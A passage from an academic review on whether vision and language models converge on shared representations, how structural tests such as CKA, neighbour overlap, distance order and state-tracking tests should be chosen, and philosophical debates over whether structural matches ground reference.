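where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models and s sets the tolerance. The table gives the share of the original score that remained.

| Tolerance s | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is automatic, because at a tolerance of 0.01 a link whose two lengths differ by only 1 percent loses almost two thirds of its weight. Few people would expect a vision model and a language model to agree that closely. It is more informative that the advantage of larger models shrank as the tolerance became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. In 143 pairs of video and language models, You and colleagues found the same pattern.

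### Which agreement implies which

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they test for agreement of different strengths. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Leaving ties aside, the main tests have this order:

| What must agree exactly | What guarantees it | Role in the dispute |
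|---|---|---|
| All distances | Nothing weaker | Prediction of Huh and colleagues' theory |
| Distances up to one scale factor | All distances | Enough to fix CKA |
| Order of all distances | Distances up to scale | A Kendall's tau of 1 |
| Each item's ranking of the others | Order of all distances | Not tested directly |
| Each item's k nearest neighbours | Each item's ranking of the others | Evidence of Huh, Gröger and Koepke and their colleagues |
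| Spanning tree | Order of all distances | Evidence of You and colleagues |

The order of all distances determines both the tree and the single-linkage clusters. But neighbours and trees don't determine each other. For example, model P shares the road's tree but not its neighbours, while model Q shares the road's nearest neighbours but not its tree.

The table shows which conclusions a perfect result would support. Real models agree only approximately, so readers can't use the table to convert a CKA of 0.6 into a guaranteed neighbour overlap.

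Trees and nearest neighbours have many links in common. The link from an item to its nearest neighbour is always in the tree, because it is that item's shortest link and the item is still unconnected when the construction reaches it. These links make up at least half of any tree. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that they made up about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared. This explains much of the correlation of 0.968 and makes tree overlap weak evidence of global agreement.

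This is still some evidence that the models share more than nearest neighbours. Nearest-neighbour links also made up 84 to 85 percent of each whole tree, so longer links were only somewhat less common among the shared links than in the trees overall. At the last layer, every pair of models shared more of these longer links than expected by chance. However, Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, which a claim of convergence requires.

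### The size of the collection sets the scale

A network that misplaces every town by a few kilometres will usually still identify each town's nearest neighbours if the towns are 50 kilometres apart. If we add towns until they are 1 kilometre apart, the same errors will make it get many of the neighbours wrong, although its map is no less accurate. The test has become finer because a town's ten nearest neighbours now cover a much smaller area. Increasing k, the number of neighbours compared, along with the number of towns keeps that area about the same.

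Shi and colleagues measured this effect on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, each containing all the smaller ones. Across 15 pairs of vision and language models, the median overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collections grew. When 10 and 100 neighbours made up the same fraction of their collections, the medians differed by at most 4 percent. With a single neighbour, the differences were up to 19 percent.

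Koepke and colleagues had also described a larger collection as a finer test, so the two papers largely agree on the cause. The collapse is a real finding about fine distinctions, but it doesn't show that agreement at the original scale was illusory. Overlaps from collections of different sizes are comparable only if k is the same fraction of each collection.

The rate of the fall also gives a rough check on how coarse the shared structure is. If two models shared only a fixed set of categories and ordered the items within each at random, doubling the collection would halve the overlap once every category had many more than ten members. The collection grew 64-fold, so the overlap should have fallen about 64-fold, but it fell only about 11-fold. The models therefore seem to share more structure than one fixed set of categories, though nested categories could produce the slower fall.

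### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues then examined why the CKA trend had weakened. If R_A and R_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in two layers, the average CKA after shuffling m items is

√(R_A R_B) / (m − 1)

Here R = (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table K. R is high when the vectors vary about equally in many directions. Two layers with 100 effective dimensions each would have a CKA of about 0.1 by chance on 1,024 items.

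The pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold for the best score over all layers, and this need not be the pair that matches best. Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a best score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. Calibration lowers the small model's score to 0.22 and the larger model's to 0.19, so the larger model now scores lower.

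Shi and colleagues measured how CKA with vision models changes with size in four families of language models. For each vision model, they computed the Spearman correlation between CKA and language-model size, then averaged the correlations over vision models.

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
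| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the layer was fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. The search over layers may therefore have caused the loss of the trend, so the question of global convergence remains open.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would remain if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it reversed, to −0.88.

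A less conspicuous choice mattered even more in one model family, BLOOMZ. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme activations before scaling each vector to unit length. With the cap, the middle layers of BLOOMZ models had trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. Without it, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. This is a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis as well as the Platonic one, because even the growth of neighbour overlap can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors.

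### Do the models agree on the order of distances?

Two models could share all their neighbours and still have a low CKA if one stretched the distances without changing their order. Shi and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, where two contrastive models with different training objectives learned the same order of distances but one compressed the long ones. If vision and language models differed only in this way, they would agree perfectly on a test of distance order.

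Different models don't come to share distances. Shi and colleagues first tried to match one model's squared distances to another's by multiplying by one constant and adding another, then by allowing any transformation that never reverses their order. Allowing these other transformations explained a further 0.04 percent of the difference between vision and language at one depth and 0.12 percent at the other, so almost all of the remaining disagreement is about which distances are longer.

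The simplified result also did not hold for small image networks trained with the two objectives. By the standard Shi and colleagues had set in advance, none of the 64 pairs of networks had even matching neighbours, and a stretch explained only 15 percent of the difference that the simpler adjustment had left.

### What each side can still claim

Huh and colleagues can still claim that models trained separately on images and text agree far more than chance about which items are similar. On small collections, better language models also tended to agree more with vision models, at least until recently. Huh and colleagues' stronger claim, that the models are approaching the same distances, has little direct support. Current models agree poorly on the lengths of distances and disagree about their order, which is evidence against the idea that they are close to sharing the same distances.

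Gröger and colleagues are right to warn about raw CKA, because its chance level rises with the number of dimensions. Their claim that models share neighbours needs to specify the size of the neighbourhood. The evidence supports agreement on the nearest 1 percent well, but not on the nearest ten of several million. Their claim that global convergence largely disappears depends on a search over layers that can itself remove a trend.

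Koepke and colleagues have good evidence that vision and language models make different fine distinctions, and that longer captions and stronger language models haven't eliminated this difference. The evidence from You and colleagues supports the claim that models agree better on which items belong together than on exact distances. Their evidence that this agreement is also global depends on the minority of tree links that don't join nearest neighbours.

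### Shared world or shared data?

Models may also agree because they learned from overlapping data. Vision and language models learn largely from the internet, where people choose what to photograph and write about. If cows appear mostly in meadows and seldom in barns in both photographs and captions, both kinds of model will place cows near grass. Their agreement would then reflect what people choose to photograph and describe, which may differ from where cows spend their time. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories.

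The proof by Huh and colleagues doesn't rule out the possibility that models agree because their data distort the world in the same way. It shows that two models agree if their data have the same pattern of co-occurrence, and two sources with the same distortions have the same pattern. Calibration can't rule this out either, because shuffling the captions breaks every connection between an image and its caption, whether that connection comes from the world or from people's habits.

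Some evidence suggests that shared training data make models more alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. Early layers tend to detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for almost any photograph. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that it concerns models trained on broad data for many tasks, and that two narrow datasets were never likely to produce the same later layers. But broader datasets also overlap more, so it is hard to tell whether large models agree because they share data or because they represent the same world.

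Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for systems that reason as people do, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Either could also make models alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

Philosophers have raised a further objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data become aligned, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. In Huh and colleagues' theory, reality consists of events, not representations, so it is unclear what it would mean for representations to converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores alone can't settle what a vector represents. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, for example, the scores can't show whether a vector represents the cow or the grass.

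A more informative experiment would use sources with different, known distortions. One model could learn from photographs that show cows mostly in meadows, and another from text that mentions them mostly in barns. If both models placed cows according to how much time real cows spend in meadows and barns, shared data could not explain the agreement. If each model reproduced the bias of its source, agreement on ordinary internet data would be much weaker evidence about the world.

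## Which test suits which kind of subject matter?

A researcher has to decide which relations among the items matter before choosing a test. Strasbourg, for example, is in France, about 400 kilometres from Paris but only a few from the German town of Kehl, across the Rhine. Its vector will be near Kehl's if a network's vectors reflect geographic distance, and near Paris's if they reflect nationality. Both arrangements are accurate, but each would do badly on a test designed for the other.

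If the size of a difference matters, as it does for places, times, colours and quantities, the test should compare the order of distances. If only membership matters, as with nationality, a group test is better, because a town near the border is just as French as one in the middle of the country. An item-by-item test suits states of a system, such as positions on a game board or junctions in a street network. Each state determines which moves are possible next, so a neural network must distinguish between states even when they look similar.

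Even where distances are meaningful, a single score for the whole range can mislead. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) tested image models on satellite pictures of tropical cyclones, which are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The models' vectors predicted pressure well overall, even for storms from a meteorological agency whose data was not used to fit the probe. But cyclones below 980 hectopascals look much alike, and the models gave similar vectors to storms at 905 and 915. A distance-order test over all the storms could miss this, because most storms in such data are moderate, with pressures near 1,000 hectopascals, so few comparisons would involve two intense storms. Scoring each part of the range separately would be safer.

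### The right distance for a ring

Sunday and Monday, like December and January, are at opposite ends of a line but next to each other on a ring. If we number the days from Monday (1) to Sunday (7), the distance between two days whose numbers differ by δ is δ on the line and the smaller of δ and 7 − δ on the ring.

The table shows how much this matters for three imaginary networks. The scores are τ_b, because many of the distances tie.

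| How the network arranges the days | Score with line distance | Score with ring distance |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly around a circle | 0.57 | 1 |
| Evenly along a line, Monday to Sunday | 1 | 0.57 |
| Two points, working days and weekend | 0.47 | 0.22 |

When the distance between days is measured along a line, a network that arranges the days in a perfect circle scores only slightly higher than one that encodes only whether a day falls on the weekend. The network that puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends scores highest.

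Music provides a more extreme example. On the circle of fifths, neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart, so C major is next to G major and F major. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) explains why this circle appears in learned vectors for chords. If a researcher measured distances in semitones instead, C major would be closest to B major and C sharp major. A network that arranged the twelve major chords in a perfect circle of fifths would then get a τ_b of −0.12.

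The statistics of the training data can suggest which distance to use. Karkada and colleagues showed that if two months' tendency to occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle, the months' vectors must form a closed loop. The main components of the vectors are sines and cosines that complete whole cycles in a year. Historical years don't form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. Storan and colleagues extend the argument to other symmetries, including those that relate chords. However, a distance chosen this way tests whether the network matches its training text, which may differ from the world.

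Another option is to try several distances and compare the fit. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did this for dates, durations and other expressions of time. For each candidate shape, they fitted a linear map W from a model's vectors x to a three-dimensional space, so that distances there would match the distances d that the shape implies. They then measured the remaining error, or *stress*, on other examples:

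S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Each shape predicts a distance d between two items. If positions are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and δ is the difference between two positions, a line predicts d = δ. A circle predicts d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)), the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. For separate categories, d is 0 within a category and 1 between categories. Some kinds of expression fitted a circle best, and others fitted a line or clusters. The best shape was similar across model families, but it could change when the prompt asked a different question about the same dates.

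Because W is fitted to the labels, it can produce a shape that the network lacks, as probes can with countries. Testing on new sentences about the same items wouldn't reveal this. Low stress for a ring is therefore weak evidence of a ring unless the other shapes fit clearly worse. Tiblias and colleagues warn that the scores for different shapes are often close, and they use statistical tests to distinguish them.

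### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months in rings. In Mistral, the words "very late on Monday" moved Monday's vector towards Tuesday's. This suggests that the ring represents time continuously, with Monday night between the two days.

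Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found little support for it. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved a day's vector around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers then changed each day's vector directly and asked the model when a train would leave. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large change in a direction off the ring changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

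They also looked for uncertainty between days. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. In ordinary web text, the vectors for one day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted the vectors for all seven days together. After the researchers removed this common shift, the vectors formed seven clusters.

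The days are therefore in the right order around the ring but behave like seven separate states. A distance-order test on seven days correctly identifies their order but doesn't test the gaps between them. To support a claim of continuity, researchers need items that belong in those gaps. Days may be a poor choice, since the calendar has no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous subjects such as colour to future work.

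### Trees

Species belong to nested groups, so a test with a single set of groups misses part of the structure. A suitable distance between two species is the number of levels up to the smallest group that contains both. For example, a robin and a penguin are one level apart because both are birds. Each is two levels from a bat, with which they share the group of four-limbed animals, and all three are three levels from a salmon. If we only sort the animals into birds, mammals and fish, the bat and the salmon are equally different from the robin.

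A distance-order test with these tree distances can detect the difference, but 4 of the 15 comparisons between distances are ties, so the highest possible τₐ is 11/15, or 0.73. In tree distances of this kind, the two largest distances among any three species are equal. Points spread along a line don't have this pattern, and we can look for it in a network's distances even without knowing the true tree.

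The tree can still be wrong for the question. A whale is closer to a cow than to a shark by descent, but closer to the shark by body shape and habitat. A language model that arranges animals by body shape and habitat would fail a test based on descent. Descent is the obvious choice for a model trained on DNA, and Goodfire reports that one such model arranges the whole tree of life on a curved surface.

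### Board positions and other states

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from Othello, a board game played on 64 squares, without giving them the board. They then used probes to recover the board position from the networks' activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear directions were enough to represent the position. Both studies were influential early work on whether a network that only predicts sequences also represents the system that produces them.

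Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that such probes, and tests of whether the next move is legal, can miss serious errors. Their clearest example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

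Their alternative applies to any system with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states in the simplest description of such a system differ in at least one legal continuation. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them may be many moves long, so looking one move ahead isn't enough. This leads to two tests.

The *compression* test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as going north then east and going east then north to the same street corner. The model should allow the same continuations after both. The score is the share of pairs for which it does. In practice, a model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent.

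The *distinction* test uses two sequences that lead to different states. B is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, and B′ is the corresponding set according to the model. *Recall* is the share of B that the model allows after the first sequence but not after the second. *Precision* is the share of B′ that is in fact legal from the first state but not the second. The random Connect Four player allows the same moves everywhere, so its recall is 0.

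### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from slight variations on those routes, and others from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Junction recovered by probe | Compression | Distinction, recall |
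|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variations | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two networks did badly on both new tests, although the first two columns suggest that all three had learned the map (the legal-turn figures are rounded up from just below 100 percent). The network trained on random walks could tell different states apart, but half the time it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same state.

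Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of this last network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors couldn't explain the first map's flaws.

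They then tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one, without closing any streets. When they replaced 1 percent of turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. When they replaced 10 percent of turns, only 6 percent of its routes were valid. The network trained on random walks still completed about half its routes when they replaced three quarters of its turns this way.

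The two Othello networks differed in a similar way. Both did well on the older tests, but only the one trained on artificial games did well on compression and distinction. It played almost perfectly after being forced to change moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### When a near match is harmless

Placing a taxi one junction from its true position would count as a success under most of the relaxed rules for near matches. For giving directions, that error can be as bad as placing the taxi across town. The two junctions may have different one-way streets, so the next turn could be illegal. Even if that turn is legal, the following ones start from the wrong place. Small error rates also add up over a long route. If each turn has an independent 99 percent chance of being legal, a route of 60 turns has only a 55 percent chance of being legal throughout.

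Some confusions do less damage, however. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internal vectors of Vafa and colleagues' network trained on random walks. Junctions with the same legal turns tended to have similar vectors. Clusters of the vectors had an adjusted mutual information of 0.57 with groups of junctions that share the same legal turns, but only 0.19 with groups of nearby junctions. If the network briefly mixed up two junctions with the same legal turns, its next turn was usually still legal, and vectors from earlier in the route could help it recover the right position. So a near match can be useful here if "near" means having the same legal turns, but much less so if it means being close on the map.

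Beckmann and colleagues also found that this network has a much better map than its routes suggest. From its vectors, they could identify 99.6 percent of junctions with at least 90 percent accuracy. Given a junction and a legal turn, a probe found the next junction 89 percent of the time, even for starting junctions it had not seen in training. A separate probe predicted the junctions' latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.99. It reached about 0.5 on an untrained network, so an untrained network is a better baseline for such a probe than zero.

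The network often failed because it lost track of its position on long routes. More than half of its illegal turns came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, which almost never occurred in training. This also affected the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the vectors at the end of both routes identified the same, correct junction, yet 94 pairs failed the test. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the starting junction was still correct in almost every case.

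Correcting the position represented inside the network after every move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69, so errors in tracking position explain some of the failures but perhaps not all. The two networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps, with only 13 and 17 percent of their junctions meeting the same 90 percent standard. So Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the map is incoherent holds up better for those two networks than for the one trained on random walks.

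More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. A standard network reached a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85 percent of routes when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Training a network to predict its own next internal vector as well as the next turn raised these figures to 0.71 and 95 percent. A network trained by another method produced about as many valid ordinary routes as the standard one but had a compression score of only 0.32, a difference that counting valid routes would not have shown.

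### How training affects which structure survives

A network trained to name digits can ignore their slant, but one trained to estimate slant can't. We might therefore expect training on categories (classification) to merge items that differ only in degree, and training on quantities (regression) to keep them apart.

Beshkov and Einevoll (2024), in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, found some evidence for this in small networks. The units in these networks output zero when their input is negative, so only some are active for any given input. If fewer units are active than the input has dimensions, the network must flatten some directions, and different inputs can end up at the same point. Beshkov and Einevoll trained networks to compute the sum of the squares of 20 numbers. Training reduced the average number of active units when the answer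 was divided into two or three levels, and increased it when the answer was left continuous. Training also made a separate network, which classified handwritten digits, flatten more directions around real digits.

All versions of the sum task used the same squared-error objective, so the difference came from the number of possible answers, not from a special classification objective. But counting active units shows only where a network must merge inputs, not whether the remaining distances are in the right order.

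The structure a network learns depends on its training data as well as on the form of the answer it gives. Language models are also trained by classification, since they predict the next token from a fixed list, yet their representations of the months form a ring because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the ring survived in static word vectors with a moderate number of dimensions. They explain that many other words also vary with the time of year, so the months' positions don't depend only on how often months occur together. The Manhattan networks all predicted the next turn, but those trained on random walks learned a far better map than those trained on shortest routes.

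### Choosing a baseline

As with the Rand index and CKA, chance alone can produce a rank correlation well above zero. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared differences between words for water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with differences between the matching temperatures in Celsius. In the small language model Gemma 2 2B, the two patterns had a Spearman correlation of 0.62. When the labels were randomly shuffled, the correlation was much lower but still averaged 0.31, because two differences that share a word resemble each other whatever the labels are.

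| Question | Structure assumed | Test | Baseline to report | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are things that are closer in the world also closer in the network? | Distances on a line, map or scale | Order of distances | Shuffled labels and rival distances | A high score means the proportions are right |
| Do the items form a cycle? | Distances around a ring | Order of ring distances | Score with line distances | A ring of items is a continuous ring |
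| Are the groups nested? | Distances in a tree | Order of tree distances | Highest possible τₐ and score with flat groups | One correct level means the whole tree is correct |
| Do the same items belong together? | Separate groups | Clustering, scored by ARI or AMI | Chance and rival groupings | A low score means the information is missing |
| Can each item be recognised from its distances? | Distances without near-symmetries | Matching without labels | 1/N for N items | A failed match means the distances disagree |
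| Does the network keep track of the exact state? | Separate states with fixed rules | Compression and distinction | Untrained network and random moves | Legal next moves mean the states are correct |

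## Does passing a structural test show that a model represents the world?

A structural test can show that the arrangement of a network's vectors matches an arrangement in the world. This match doesn't by itself show that the network *represents* cities or colours, since two rivers can have the same bends without either being a map of the other. A representation is also about something and can be wrong about it.

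### Newman's objection

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world but not its qualities. For example, we may infer that the causes of musical notes form a series that corresponds to pitch, without knowing what those causes are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He took "the same structure" to mean an isomorphism. A drawing can therefore have the same structure as a group of people if it has a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

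Newman objected that such a claim is almost empty if nobody specifies the relation, because any collection of the right size has some relation with the required structure. For example, we can pair a spoon, a comet, a violin and a whale with the towns a, b, c and d, and define the "separation" of two objects as the distance in kilometres between their towns. The four objects then have exactly the structure of the road, and a distance-order test would give a Kendall's tau of 1, but we would learn only that there are four of them.

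Newman showed that it doesn't help much to require a real relation instead of a mere list of pairs like this separation. Suppose we need a relation that holds between one thing and each of three others, but not among those three. If we name the first a and the others α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation with the right structure. Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance if we know only their structure, so he thought we couldn't dismiss this one as unimportant. He concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns "a given, definite, relation".

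Researchers run the same risk if they choose the relation after seeing the vectors. A flexible enough probe can assign any coordinates to any set of distinct vectors. A linear probe can do the same for linearly independent vectors, so vectors that only identify countries can appear to encode a map. Testing on new kinds of items helps, because a relation defined by a list has no entries for them.

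The objection is much stronger against some tests than others. For the four towns, we can count how many of the 24 one-to-one pairings of towns with towns preserve each kind of structure:

| What the pairing must preserve | Pairings that succeed |
|---|---|
| Bare distinctness | 24 |
| The groups {a, b} and {c, d} | 8 |
| The order of all six distances | 1 |

If a test requires only that different items have different vectors (the discrete topology), every pairing passes, so passing shows only how many different vectors there are. Newman thought Russell's account would similarly leave us knowing only how many things the world contains. When a researcher fixes the distance measure and the labels in advance, only the correct pairing preserves the order of distances. With a hundred towns and no ties, that is one pairing in about 10¹⁵⁸. Researchers can shuffle the labels to check that a match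 is not as easy to get as Newman feared.

### Two levels of isomorphism

Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, argues that we make claims of isomorphism on two levels and should judge them by different standards. On the formal level, we compare mathematical models, such as two distance matrices, and can prove whether they are isomorphic. On the conceptual level, we claim that two things in the world have corresponding parts and relations, and that there is some reason for the correspondence. A distance matrix is only a model of the Earth or of a network, and each can be modelled by many different matrices.

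Isaac thinks Newman wrongly applied a fact from the formal level to the conceptual one. Set theory counts any list of pairs as a relation, but a question about isomorphism normally concerns relations we already have in mind. For example, the usual order of the fractions doesn't match that of the whole numbers, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. There are as many fractions as whole numbers, so someone could arrange the fractions in a new order that does match, but this wouldn't show that the usual orders match.

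Isaac also requires a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. In the late 1950s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel knew that nerves carry a pattern from a cat's eye to its visual cortex, but not which features of a scene the cells there respond to. They tried spots of light and various images without success. Then they accidentally pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. They had to discover the matching structure because they could not just define one.

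Language models have a plausible mechanism too, since they learn from text in which neighbouring places tend to be mentioned together. So Isaac's reply separates a network's map from the spoon and the comet. But if the reply is right, a match isn't enough by itself. The reply also leaves us to choose which relations count, because Isaac holds that our methods, not the world, make them relevant. That seems reasonable for a scientific theory, which people interpret and use. It's less satisfying for a network, because what a network represents shouldn't depend on what a researcher thought to measure.

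### Form without meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus has learned the form of the language without the meaning, because it has never encountered a coconut, for example, and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" to one.

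They also predicted that the octopus would fail at some point, for example if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This is a good reply to the prediction, but the main argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because even an octopus that never made a mistake might be sending signals that only the islanders understand.

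Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, says the argument assumes that there is no reference without causal contact, and objects that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world. In the octopus example, suppose the islander often mentions how long it takes to walk between the hut, the spring and the palm grove, among other places. With enough of these times, the octopus could work out the layout of the island, though not its orientation or which of two mirror-image maps is correct. If it then used the layout to answer a question about a walk that nobody had mentioned, it would be odd to say that it had learned only form, even though it still wouldn't know what a spring is. The thought experiment therefore makes a stronger case that text alone can't teach what things are like than that it can't teach how they are related.

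Coelho Mollo and Millière also try to weaken the intuition by imagining an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict millions of these recordings. The network would have much richer data than a language model, but it would also have no direct contact with the things recorded. If lack of direct contact is the problem, adding pictures and sounds to the training data doesn't solve it.

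### Can structure alone fix reference?

Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) argues that structural similarity can connect a model's vectors to things outside language, as Søgaard had also argued in 2022 and 2023. This similarity is a second-order isomorphism, the match between relations that Shepard and Chipman described. Søgaard replies to Newman that the distance measure is fixed. If it is always cosine distance, a match is no longer guaranteed.

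That answers the triviality objection, but it doesn't show that the network uses cosine distance. Søgaard says that language models use cosine distances directly to draw inferences. This is doubtful as a general claim, because later layers typically apply learned linear maps to the vectors before comparing them, and those maps can change which vectors are close.

Two languages, or images and words, can be aligned with few or no matched examples. Søgaard's main argument is that this would be impossible if models learned only how words relate to other words, so they must have learned more. The claim that it would be impossible seems too strong. People who speak different languages write about many of the same things, so the relations among their words can be similar, and two sets of vectors that recorded only those relations could then be aligned. Researchers first did this with static word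 vectors, which are built from exactly such relations.

But Søgaard claims empirical support only for *weak* reference, which is a connection to some other representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors. *Strong* reference is a connection to the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that establishing only weak reference leaves the original problem unsolved, because we still need to know what connects the image model's vectors to the world.

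Letting structure alone decide what refers to what also creates a problem. In model Q, which swaps a with b and c with d, the pairing that best preserves distances matches no town's vector to that town. Under a purely structural theory, the vector for a would refer to b, even though it came from the name of a. It seems much more natural to say that the vector refers to a but puts it in the wrong place, which requires something besides structure to connect the vector to its town. Søgaard reaches a mixed view of this kind, in which structure naturally fixes the reference of colour words, while proper names depend more on chains of people who pass them on.

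### Causes and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding", such as linking words to sensory representations or to a database. Only *referential grounding* connects a representation to things in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks they leave the problem unsolved.

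They accept that language models match some of the structure of colour and space, but they think such matches are too easy to find to ground reference on their own. They add two conditions from philosophical theories of representation. One is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. The other is a history of learning or selection that gives an internal state a function. Having a function makes error possible. For example, a brain cell whose function is to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge.

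According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, text-only models can meet the causal condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned the word from others. A language model learns the word from people's writing, which connects it to uranium in the same indirect way.

The history condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next piece of text is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kinds they prefer. They argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires a function that depends on how the world is. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. When they share a mistake, training favours it, so the function might be to agree with the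 raters.

Søgaard has a different objection to the idea that training on feedback is what makes a model refer to the world. Suppose a model already answers so well that this training changes none of its parameters. Søgaard finds it absurd that the trained copy would refer to the world and the original would not, when the two are identical.

A defender could reply that history matters in other cases too. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, even if no test can tell it from a real one. This makes the result less strange. But if only one of two identical models refers to the world, reference can't explain the difference between good and bad answers, because both models behave identically.

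### Does the network use the match?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies a condition that many philosophers accept in some form. A correspondence gives a system's internal states content only if the system *exploits* it, meaning that its use of the correspondence explains its success at some task. Williams divides this condition into two parts.

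*Causal sensitivity* requires that the internal relation affect later processing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines neurons that differ slightly in colour, with shades that happen to mirror some relation among things in the environment. No process in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. Distances between vectors may also fail this requirement, since Cain changed them without changing any prediction. A match in distances therefore doesn't by itself show that later layers depend on those distances.

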